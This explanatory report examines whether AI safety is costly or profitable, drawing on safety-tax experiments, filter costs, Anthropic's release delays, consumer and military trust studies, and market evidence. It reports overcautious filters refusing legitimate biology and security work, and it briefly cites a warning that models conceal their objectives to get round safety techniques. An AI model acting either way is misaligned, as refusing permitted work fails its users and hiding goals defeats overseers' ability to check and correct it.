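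Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when they separated the two goals. A model that had learned mainly to recognise helpful replies did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, presumably because refusing is often harmless but unhelpful. Larger models were better at recognising both. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a large model can be both safer and more useful than its raw version, but weaker evidence that refusing doesn't make a model less useful.

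### Three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, described three disadvantages a safer model can have in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: it may perform worse, be more expensive to develop, or be released later. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date. Measurements on models are most usefully divided into lost ability, added computation and added calendar time.

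Wrongful refusals count as lost ability, because a model that refuses a harmless question it could answer doesn't help the person asking. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used, although Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

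A company can sometimes make up for a safer model's lost ability with more computing power. If the safer model matches the original only by answering every question twice and keeping the better answer, it needs twice the computing power, which Leike calls a 100 percent tax. He thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model.

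### Lost ability in reasoning models

Newer evidence shows that safety training can seriously damage a model's abilities. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are much better than earlier models at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, in which the model refuses after a short, fixed thought, and SafeChain, in which it reasons at length first.

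They then tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of PhD-level science questions, and measured how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
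| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain harmed the model's reasoning much less, but it also reduced harmful answers much less. Two other reasoning models built on the same base lost about 15 points of accuracy on the science questions with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one of them lost only 1 point, while the other lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

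Huang and colleagues used a crude form of safety training. They trained on safety examples alone, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had reduced the loss of ability by mixing in other text. Some of the questions that Huang's paper classed as harmful were also mild, such as a request for the F-word in Spanish. If a company had more money and better data, its model would probably lose less ability than these figures suggest.

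Two papers from 2026 support that guess. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* traces part of the loss to training a model to imitate text it did not write. Imitation changes how the model writes the whole answer, although only a few words may determine whether it is safe. The paper proposes letting the model write its own answers and concentrating the corrections on those words. *SafeSteer* uses a similar idea and needs only 100 harmful examples, less than 1 percent of the data that earlier methods used. It scored well on seven safety tests and lost very little on five tests of general ability.

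Researchers disagree about whether some loss of capability is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable and notes that a slight loss remained even after attempts to reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. In Huang's experiments, changing the training examples cut one model's loss from 15 points to 1, but training on the new examples removed far fewer harmful answers.

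*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as J(θ₀) − J(θ), the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero. By this definition, the tax on s1.1-32B was 30.9 points (63.4 − 32.5) with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain.

The SafeChain version of the model loses less ability than the DirectRefusal version, but it is also less safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes setting a safety target first and then measuring how much ability a model loses in reaching it. If the target were harmful answers to at most 1 percent of the questions, DirectRefusal would meet it with a loss of 30.9 points, and SafeChain would miss it by a wide margin. These figures don't show how much ability the model would lose if SafeChain were brought to the same target.

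### What filters cost

Companies also add filters to their finished models. A filter is usually a smaller AI model that blocks dangerous-looking requests and answers. It doesn't reduce what the main model can do, but it uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described Anthropic's early filters against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype put security first and refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much to be practical. An improved version for chemical weapons refused only about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Running the model with it took 23.7 percent more computing. In automated tests with disguised harmful requests, it raised the share blocked from 14 percent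 to 95 percent.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described filters that need much less computing power. The first check adds almost no computation because it uses signals that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. It passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of the total, to a filter that needs more computation. The team ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared it with their earlier designs.

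| Filter | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads requests and answers together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system would add less than 1 percent to the computation needed to run a model, assuming the older design still added 23.7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the first paper's 0.38 percent. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so the new design explains little of that improvement. The reduction in computation is much clearer, and the final system was also the hardest to defeat.

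Safeguards that make a model only slightly less useful on average can still make it much less useful for some users. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with the same underlying model but stricter safeguards. At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and usually passed them to a weaker model.

The newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* how this affected outside tests. The testing company Vals AI first let the weaker model answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, and from second place to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. A biologist would have got little from the new model, though users who never asked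 about biology or security might hardly have noticed the filters.

In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help with laboratory results and many clinical tasks, but it still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional drug development. However, a security filter that Anthropic added in June interrupted harmless coding work more often than the previous one, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The next version, Fable 5.1, averaged about 60 percent fewer such interruptions per coding session than Fable 5, according to an Anthropic statement that Logan Kelly quoted on the site Waxell.

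### The calendar

Anthropic could have avoided many of Fable 5's wrongful refusals by releasing it later. The company wrote that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". It chose to launch with very broad filters and refine them afterwards, so other customers got the model sooner but biologists had legitimate requests refused. An experiment that counted only the refusals would leave out the delay that the broad filters helped to avoid.

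Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's security safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. This presumably slowed those teams' projects, but no test of the model could detect the delay.

Experiments on models rarely measure calendar time. Huang and colleagues reported that their safety training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight powerful chips. A company also has to collect the examples, test the result, fix any problems and decide whether the model is ready. Sharma and colleagues estimated that outside testers spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype filter. That averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 active testers, which could fit into one week or be spread over several months, so we can infer little from it about how long testing would delay a release.

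Leike gave one of the few direct figures, writing that aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months in all and that the company could later produce a pretty good model within three months by reusing data and code. These are an insider's rough figures, and much of the work made the model more useful as well as safer. Leike also warned that the time might rise again because more capable models will eventually need new techniques.

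Hiring more people shortens the process only up to a point, because many steps have to happen in order. Contractors cannot rank a model's answers before it produces them, and testers cannot check the final safeguards before engineers build them.

The time that safety work adds to a release is also hard to measure, because a company releases each model only once. Researchers can train two versions of a model and give both the same test, but to measure the delay they would need to know when the company would have released the same model if it had cared less about safety.

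A short delay can cost much more than a good filter. Suppose, as in the earlier testing example, that each week of waiting costs a company $10 million. Suppose also that running the model costs $5 million a week and a filter adds 1 percent, or $50,000. One week's delay then costs as much as running the filter for 200 weeks, or nearly four years. So a company with excellent filters could still be under heavy pressure to skip the last week of testing.

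### Where safety and usefulness part

Safety and usefulness coincide most clearly when a failure would hurt the customer. People want a model that follows their instructions and doesn't make things up. Halving InstructGPT's rate of invented material made it a better product and also less likely to mislead anyone who relied on a customer's work.

More caution doesn't always help the customer, even when the aim is honesty. InstructGPT sometimes gave hedged answers to simple questions. For example, its answer to what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging arose because their contractors had rewarded humility too much.

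Safety conflicts more directly with usefulness when a model refuses a paying user. Anthropic tells security professionals that its filters may interrupt work such as analysing malware or checking whether a software flaw is exploitable. It offers looser filters to those who qualify for its verification programme. This helps legitimate customers, but they must first apply and prove who they are.

Better filters can reduce this conflict, but they can't remove it where harmless and harmful work look the same. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A filter that processes only the request may not be able to detect how the user intends to use the answer.

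Holding back a finished model affects every customer, including those who would never have asked it anything dangerous. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 so that safety could keep up. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also announced a six-week delay to its next one. Researchers most often measure the alignment tax by how much ability a model loses and how much more computing power it needs. A model waiting on a company's servers loses no ability and needs almost no computing power, so its alignment tax is close to zero by both measures, however much the company loses by waiting.

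## Experiments and surveys on people: who rewards safety, and what a profit argument does to commitment

Delaying a product for safety costs a company less if its customers will pay extra for that caution. Researchers have tested whether people reward safety, both in markets and in the armed forces. Other experiments, relevant to an institution's reasons for caution, test whether people who value something for its usefulness turn against it once it stops being useful.

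### What consumers will pay for

Nearly everybody prefers a safe product to an otherwise identical unsafe one, so asking people only about safety reveals little. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between products that differ in several ways, often including price. The method assumes that people pick the option they value most, so their repeated choices show how much of one feature they would give up for another. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method to compare the ethical principles that people in different cultures want AI systems to follow.

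In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents chose between monthly plans for an AI assistant. The researchers randomly varied the price and three other features: whether people at the company could review the user's conversations, whether the company could train its models on the user's data, and whether answers could be sponsored. They gave each plan a utility, U:

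U = β₁·Review + β₂·Train + β₃·Ads + β₄·Price + ε

Review, Train and Ads equal 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β measures how much a feature, or an extra dollar, changes the plan's appeal, and ε stands for everything else that affects the choice. Dividing β₁ by β₄ gives the price cut that would make up for human review. With invented coefficients of −0.56 for β₁ and −0.05 for β₄, that cut is $11.20 a month. At the same price, 64 percent of people would choose a plan without human review over an otherwise identical plan with it, and the $11.20 cut would bring that share down to half.

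The real respondents would also pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and only $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Price was still the main reason for 38 percent of their choices.

All three features protect only the person who pays. Avoiding human review may even make other people less safe, since a reviewer can catch a user planning a crime when an automatic filter has missed it. A company that simply followed its customers' wishes on review would earn more by monitoring users less closely.

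Nobody in that experiment had to pay, and people are often more generous with imaginary money than with their own. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) used real payoffs. Its 610 participants visited a simulated online shop that offered to personalise its service with AI, and some risked exposing personal data if they accepted. The researchers kept the payoff from using the AI the same in every group to separate a dislike of losing privacy from a dislike of risk in general. When participants didn't know how likely the harm was, those whose privacy was at stake were substantially less likely to use the AI.

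Participants also stated how much they would pay for a label that revealed whether future AI systems had data security problems. On average, they offered more than its theoretical value to them. The researchers concluded that paying a third party to verify privacy doesn't have to put a company at a competitive disadvantage. This is good evidence that trust brings customers, as long as an independent party checks the seller. But the label in the experiment was always accurate, and no auditor of a real AI model can guarantee that.

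*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and found that those who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee. Each additional unit of trust multiplied the odds by 1.52, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 60 percent. Among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. Worry about privacy did not predict whether people would pay, but among those willing to make a one-time payment, worried people offered somewhat more. The survey cannot show that safer products create trust, because people who like new technology may both trust AI and buy it.

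Someone can therefore care about privacy without being any more likely to choose a product that protects it. People can answer a survey without giving anything up, but when they buy a product they also consider price and convenience. Real purchases, such as those that followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, are better evidence, although customers may have many reasons for making them.

Corporate buyers may behave differently from these consumers. A bank's purchasing manager spends the bank's money and could lose their job over a leak, so the bank may pay far more for data protection than an individual would. But it has no more reason than an individual to pay for the safety of people it will never deal with.

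### What officers want from AI weapons

In the military version of the argument, soldiers must trust AI before they will use it properly. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, tested what earns that trust in an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied at random in nine respects, including precision, effect on civilians and which other countries had adopted the technology.

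Lushenko converted their answers, which ranged from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25.

| Change in the AI technology | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
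| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

The officers' trust fell most when civilians suffered, by about one and a quarter steps, even though harm to civilians is an externality for the officers as users. The need for users' trust may therefore protect outsiders better in an army than in a consumer market. Lushenko points out that officers train to protect civilians and have legal, moral and strategic reasons for doing so.

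Civilian casualties ranged from almost none to a very large number, while the contribution to the mission rose only from medium to high. A wider range usually produces a larger effect, so the table does not prove that officers care six times as much about civilians as about winning. One officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

Both American and international regulation increased trust. Officers who wanted Congress to approve military AI also trusted it more, although this result was only marginally significant. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong, so some of the officers' support for oversight may be self-protection. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the American public's attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on whether people think the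 weapons make more mistakes than systems with human operators.

### Adoption without trust

A consumer who distrusts a chatbot can cancel the subscription, but an officer may be under orders to use a system. Officers can even approve of AI they distrust. Lushenko (2023) called this a serious problem in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. If distrust doesn't stop an army from adopting a weapon, the army has less reason to make the weapon trustworthy.

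Competition can also increase support for a weapon without making it any safer. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 about developing AI-enabled weapons, and 39 percent were in favour and 48 percent opposed. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was working on such weapons, as reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In Lushenko's experiment, by contrast, officers' trust did not differ significantly according to whether a rival or an ally had adopted the same technology. One officer pointed out that if China had it, China might also have found ways to counter it. A rival's programme may therefore increase public support for a weapon without increasing trust among the officers who have to use it.

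More trust doesn't always make a system more useful either. If software identifies targets correctly nine times out of ten, an officer who accepts every recommendation repeats its mistakes, and one who ignores it gains nothing. Psychologists call these errors automation bias and algorithm aversion. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

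Defense One (2026) described a study of both errors at West Point, the US Army's academy. The researchers gave 236 cadets a target identification task and compared them with a similar group of civilians from several countries. One of their hypotheses was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty outputs. An army whose soldiers make either error may benefit more from a system if it teaches them when to rely on it and when to doubt it. Convincing them that the system is safe could make it more dangerous if they stopped checking its outputs.

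### When a fine becomes a price

The profit argument could also weaken the commitment to safety it is meant to support. Economists say a financial motive crowds out a moral one when people who used to act from duty start to calculate what they would gain instead.

The best-known example comes from ten Israeli day-care centres, where Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high even after the centres abolished the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation was that the fine worked like a price, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe it in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* Parents had felt bad about making a teacher wait, but now they could see the extra time as something they had bought.

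A modest fine for releasing an unsafe AI model might have a similar effect, if managers came to see it as a launch fee. But the study is small, and *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) notes that the original data consisted only of weekly averages for each centre, which cannot show whether many parents became slightly less punctual or a few stopped trying to be on time. The parents also knew the teacher they were keeping waiting, whereas a company doesn't know the future victims of a cyberattack, so it may have less moral motive to begin with.

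A fine also differs from an argument because it changes what people pay, whereas an executive who tells staff that safety brings in customers changes only how they think about safety. Studies of what happens when organisations give different reasons for the same policy are therefore more relevant, and many of them concern diversity in hiring.

### The business case for diversity

A company can justify diversity instrumentally, with the business case that diverse teams perform better, or non-instrumentally, with the fairness case that diversity is the right thing to do. Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan used an algorithm to classify the public statements of the 500 largest American companies. They found that 78 percent made the business case and fewer than 5 percent made the fairness case, according to their summary, *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*.

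Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, then ran five experiments on how people react to these statements. They randomly assigned participants to read different reasons for valuing diversity and asked how much they would expect to belong at the company. The participants included 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, 480 African American students and two groups of job seekers in science and engineering. The business case made people from underrepresented groups expect to belong less, which made them less interested in joining. In some of the experiments, a company that stated its commitment without giving a reason did best. The fairness case made people slightly more worried about stereotyping than giving no reason did, but it raised their worry by less than half as much as the business case.

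The business case put people off largely because they expected the company to judge them by stereotypes about their group. A safety engineer who reads that safety is profitable has no such worry, so these results are weak evidence that an AI company would put off recruits, on whom the race to the top depends, by making that argument. The engineer might suspect that the company will abandon safety when profits fall, but Georgeac and Rattan did not test that suspicion.

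Other research has found less evidence of a difference between the reasons. *Making the Case for Diversity* (Hu, Chang and Milkman, 2022) studied how the reason for a diversity hire affected new team members' sense of belonging, commitment to the team and desire to work hard. The results did not differ significantly between reasons, although people who received no information did better than those who learned that they were diversity hires. *Bridging the past or breaking from it* (Kukula et al., 2024) described the wider research on business and moral arguments as inconsistent.

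Employees may want to hear both the business case and the fairness case for diversity. Catalyst, an organisation that promotes women at work, surveyed 6,800 employees in 11 countries for *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives*. Nearly half wanted their organisation to make both cases. Among those who preferred one, more than twice as many chose the fairness case as the business case.

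An instrumental reason for a commitment may also change what people think they have committed to. In *What Is Good Isn't Always Fair*, White participants who read that diversity was good for organisations adopted a broader definition of diversity. Under a broader definition, a company can meet its diversity target without hiring more people from the groups it originally had in mind. "Safety" could broaden in the same way. A company that values safety because it reassures customers might come to count reducing embarrassing answers as safety work, and report steady progress while it does less about bioweapons. This is only an analogy, but it suggests how a commitment could weaken without anyone deciding to drop it.

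### When the benefit disappears

The management scholar Sarah Kaplan has claimed that when a company's performance falls, people who believe in the business case for diversity are more likely to support dropping its diversity programmes (quoted in Patti, 2020, *There Is No Business Case For Social & Cultural Advancement*). An AI company whose caution has become expensive is in a similar position.

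Kauff, Schmid and Christ (2020), in *When good for business is not good enough*, tested a related idea in four German experiments. In one, 109 people without an immigrant background believed they were working online in a group. Some groups appeared to include immigrants, and the researchers invented the groups' results. People who thought diversity was useful felt warmer towards immigrants. Each extra point on the measure of this belief went with 2.1 more points of warmth, on a ten-point scale, when a mixed group had done well, but only 1.2 when it had done badly. But the figure was also low, at 1.3, when an all-German group had done badly, so the result may simply have disappointed participants.

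In the other three experiments, participants read either that diversity was useful or that justice required supporting refugees or foreign students. They then read that these newcomers had been a benefit or a burden. If support based on usefulness is more fragile, reading that they were a burden should have increased prejudice more among participants who had read the usefulness argument.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in prejudice after the usefulness argument | Increase after the justice argument | p-value of the difference |
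|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, 2015 | 306 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Exchange students, 2016 | 345 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Refugees, 2019–20 | 629 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The increases are differences between average scores on a seven-point scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of argument had no effect. The two p-values for refugees also take account of participants' political views. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and none of the experiments produced one. The results fit the prediction in two experiments and go slightly against it in the third. Kauff and colleagues concluded that they had found no robust effect.

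A small effect could still exist. The researchers aimed for 787 participants in the largest experiment but had 629 after exclusions. Participants also read only a short paragraph, which may affect them much less than years of hearing that safety wins customers would affect a company's staff.

Still, there is only weak evidence that hearing an instrumental argument makes people less committed. Logically, an institution with only instrumental reasons for safety should stop adding it when more no longer benefits the institution, but that doesn't show how people respond to the argument. Moral arguments can also backfire. In the 2015 experiment, at the height of a heated German debate about refugees, people who read the justice argument expressed more prejudice overall than those who read that refugees were useful.

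### Persuading a manager

*The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) reports three field surveys and an experiment with written scenarios on how employees can win managers over to a social cause. Moral language was the most effective way, especially when employees connected it to the organisation's own values or mission. It seemed to work by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing. Employees, however, often assume that managers will listen only to financial arguments.

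One of the surveys asked 141 working adults to recall raising an issue with a superior, such as disaster relief or racial inequality at work. Another covered 176 people, including employees and the managers they had tried to persuade. The employees described their arguments, and the managers rated how successful they had been. According to Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause*, moral arguments were less effective when the issue did not fit the company's goals. For example, a water utility is easier to interest in a campaign for clean drinking water than a paper mill is.

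A safety researcher at Anthropic can appeal to the public benefit purpose in the company's charter, so moral language should be relatively effective there. An army's mission is to win wars, so an officer who wants more testing may do better to argue, as the Defense Innovation Board did, that an advantage gained by sacrificing the country's values defeats its own purpose. But surveys of past conversations cannot fully separate the effect of an argument from the character of the manager who heard it. They also measure whether managers take up a cause, which is easier than keeping to it when a rival is about to launch.

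### From people to institutions

None of these experiments tested whether institutions that adopt safety for instrumental reasons drop it sooner than others. To test this, researchers would have to give similar organisations the same safety rule but different reasons for following it, raise the cost of keeping it and record which gave it up first. They could try this with teams of managers running simulated companies, though these would have no real investors and could not really go bankrupt.

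Even a clear result about individuals would not show what an institution will do, because its conduct can change while everyone's beliefs stay the same. Investors may replace a company's chief executive, for example, and the company may then act differently even though its staff are as committed to safety as before. A rule can also outlast the beliefs behind it if it is written into a statute that nobody has the votes to repeal. In a government department, the officials who gave the original reason for caution may have left office by the time caution becomes expensive, and their successors may never have believed that reason.

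## What markets and company accounts show

Experiments can isolate a single motive, but researchers have to look at accounts, injury records and share prices to learn whether careful companies make more money. Most of this evidence comes from industries other than AI, because Anthropic published its first detailed accounts only in October 2026.

### Responsible companies and their profits

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared companies' profits with their social performance, meaning how well they treat workers, customers, neighbours and the environment. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does it Pay to Be Good...And Does it Matter?*, combined 251 such studies. The average correlation was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that less than 2 percent of the variation in profits is associated with variation in social performance.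 The more recent studies found a weaker link.

The link with financial performance was clearly stronger for misdeeds that had become public. This fits the argument that safety helps a company by preventing accidents and scandals, but the finding gives companies no reason to worry about misconduct that nobody will discover.

A correlation also doesn't show what causes it. Responsible conduct may raise profits, or profitable companies may be able to afford more of it, as Shleifer's account of ethics under competition would suggest. Good managers might produce both. Any of these would give a small positive correlation, but only the first would mean that a company can raise its profits by behaving better.

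An earlier review, *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003), was more favourable. It covered 33,878 observations and concluded that social responsibility was "likely to pay off". The link was stronger when researchers measured responsibility by a company's reputation. But people may assume that a profitable company is also well run in other ways, so its reputation for responsibility may partly reflect its financial success. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015), a meta-analysis with the same number of observations, suggests that the academic field in which researchers published also shaped their findings.

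Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, investigated why six influential articles in one journal had reached conflicting conclusions from the same social ratings and the same financial database. The articles differed in how they measured profit, which ratings they counted and what else they adjusted for. Berchicci and King tried 3,200 combinations of such choices on data from 2,024 companies.

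Berchicci and King's results depended most on whether they compared companies with each other or each company with itself in other years. In simple comparisons between companies, those with better ratings did better financially, whichever version of the ratings they used. When they compared each company only with itself, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates were positive, and none of those was statistically significant. The rest were negative, but only 6 percent were statistically significant.

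An invented example shows how both patterns can be true. Company A has a social rating of 8 and a profit margin of 12 percent, while company B has a rating of 4 and a margin of 6 percent. Each raises its rating by one point, and its margin falls by half a point. The company with the better rating is still more profitable, but both would have earned more that year if they had not raised their ratings.

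A company deciding whether to add a month of testing needs the comparison with itself over time, because extra testing would not remove the other differences between it and its competitors. That comparison is discouraging for the claim that safety pays. But it uses year-to-year changes, so it may miss a benefit that takes a decade to arrive, as a good reputation might. The ratings also mix product safety with matters such as diversity and community relations, which may affect profits quite differently.

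### Inspections at random

Researchers could avoid the problem of reverse causation if somebody made randomly chosen companies safer. California's workplace safety regulator did something close to this by inspecting randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't.

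The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26 percent lower. The researchers found no evidence that the improvement came with lower sales, fewer jobs, worse credit ratings or a greater risk of closing.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that some employers can become noticeably safer without putting their business at risk. It doesn't show that safety gave them an advantage, because the study did not find that they sold more. A sample of this size could also miss a small gain or loss.

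The employers made these improvements only once an inspector might fine them. If the improvements were cheap, managers had been overlooking them, so self-interest may not lead a company to make all the safety improvements that would pay for themselves. The argument that safety benefits the company is also stronger for workplace injuries than for AI. An employer whose staff get hurt faces higher insurance premiums and lost working days, whereas an AI company may never meet the victims of a misused model. A factory can also usually keep selling its products while it fits a guard to a machine, but an AI company that holds back a model has nothing new to sell until the work is finished.

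### Incidents and share prices

Share prices offer a quicker test, because investors react to news within minutes. In an event study, economists work out how a share would normally have moved on a given day and subtract this from how it actually moved. If R is the share's return and M the market's, the abnormal return is

A = R − (α + βM)

where α and β come from the share's past behaviour, usually over several months. Suppose that α is 0 and β is 1.5. If the share falls 4 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent, its abnormal return is −4 + 3, or −1 percent. Averaging over many similar events removes much of the unrelated news.

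This method is hard to apply to AI incidents. Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November 2026, and AI models are only one part of the business at companies as large as Google and Microsoft. Incidents also tend to reveal several things at once. Reuters reported in February 2023 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement. The mistake endangered nobody, and Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting mainly to a sign that Google was behind. A fall for that reason gives a company a motive to hurry as well as to check its facts.

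In one contrary case, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, after Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors thought that caution destroyed value, the shares might have been expected to fall.

But the shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few to estimate α and β. Their price had also been volatile. It opened 34 percent above the $83 offer price on the first day, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported a 6 percent fall before trading began on the second. Over the weekend before the announcement, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. An investor who believed them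 might have bought the shares for that reason alone.

Investors may already have known about part of the delay. On the day of the listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus described a delay of more than a month to a new base model, because the company wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If this was the first part of the same delay, investors learned on 30 November mostly that it would last somewhat longer.

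The reaction would be hard to interpret even without these complications. In his announcement, Amodei also asked lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Investors who expected such a law may have been pleased that Anthropic's rivals would have to slow down too. Investors might also have taken the extra security as a sign that the next model would be unusually capable.

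Investors who dislike a future delay will find it easier to sell their shares than to overrule Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders control has "50.1% of the total voting power" on matters that go to stockholders generally. This arrangement protects managers equally whether they choose caution or speed.

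### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares in the United States can be liable if its prospectus misleads investors, so its lawyers have good reason to mention anything that might go wrong. Partly as a result, Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 contains arguments for and against the claim that safety is good for business. Anthropic told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, but that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than its rivals'. In the version that EconoTimes described, Anthropic added that safety measures might affect revenue growth, and that the directors' duties to other people might conflict with the company's financial performance.

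These statements describe what may happen, so an investor can't tell from them how large either effect would be. They were also written with an audience in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He thought that Anthropic was downplaying both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A company that mainly sold its safety to investors would presumably have emphasized both.

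Mowshowitz also highlighted what he considered the core of the business plan, using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it holds back from this work, which many safety researchers regard as especially dangerous. A week later the company amended the filing to warn that it might soon meet its own safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching that point would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's safety rules may therefore restrict the research that it says it needs to stay competitive.

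Nolan quotes a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline", since the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. This is a further problem for the trust argument, because Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests assumes that the carmaker can tell whether the car is safe. If an AI company becomes less able to tell whether its models are safe, its published tests should reassure customers less, however honest it is.

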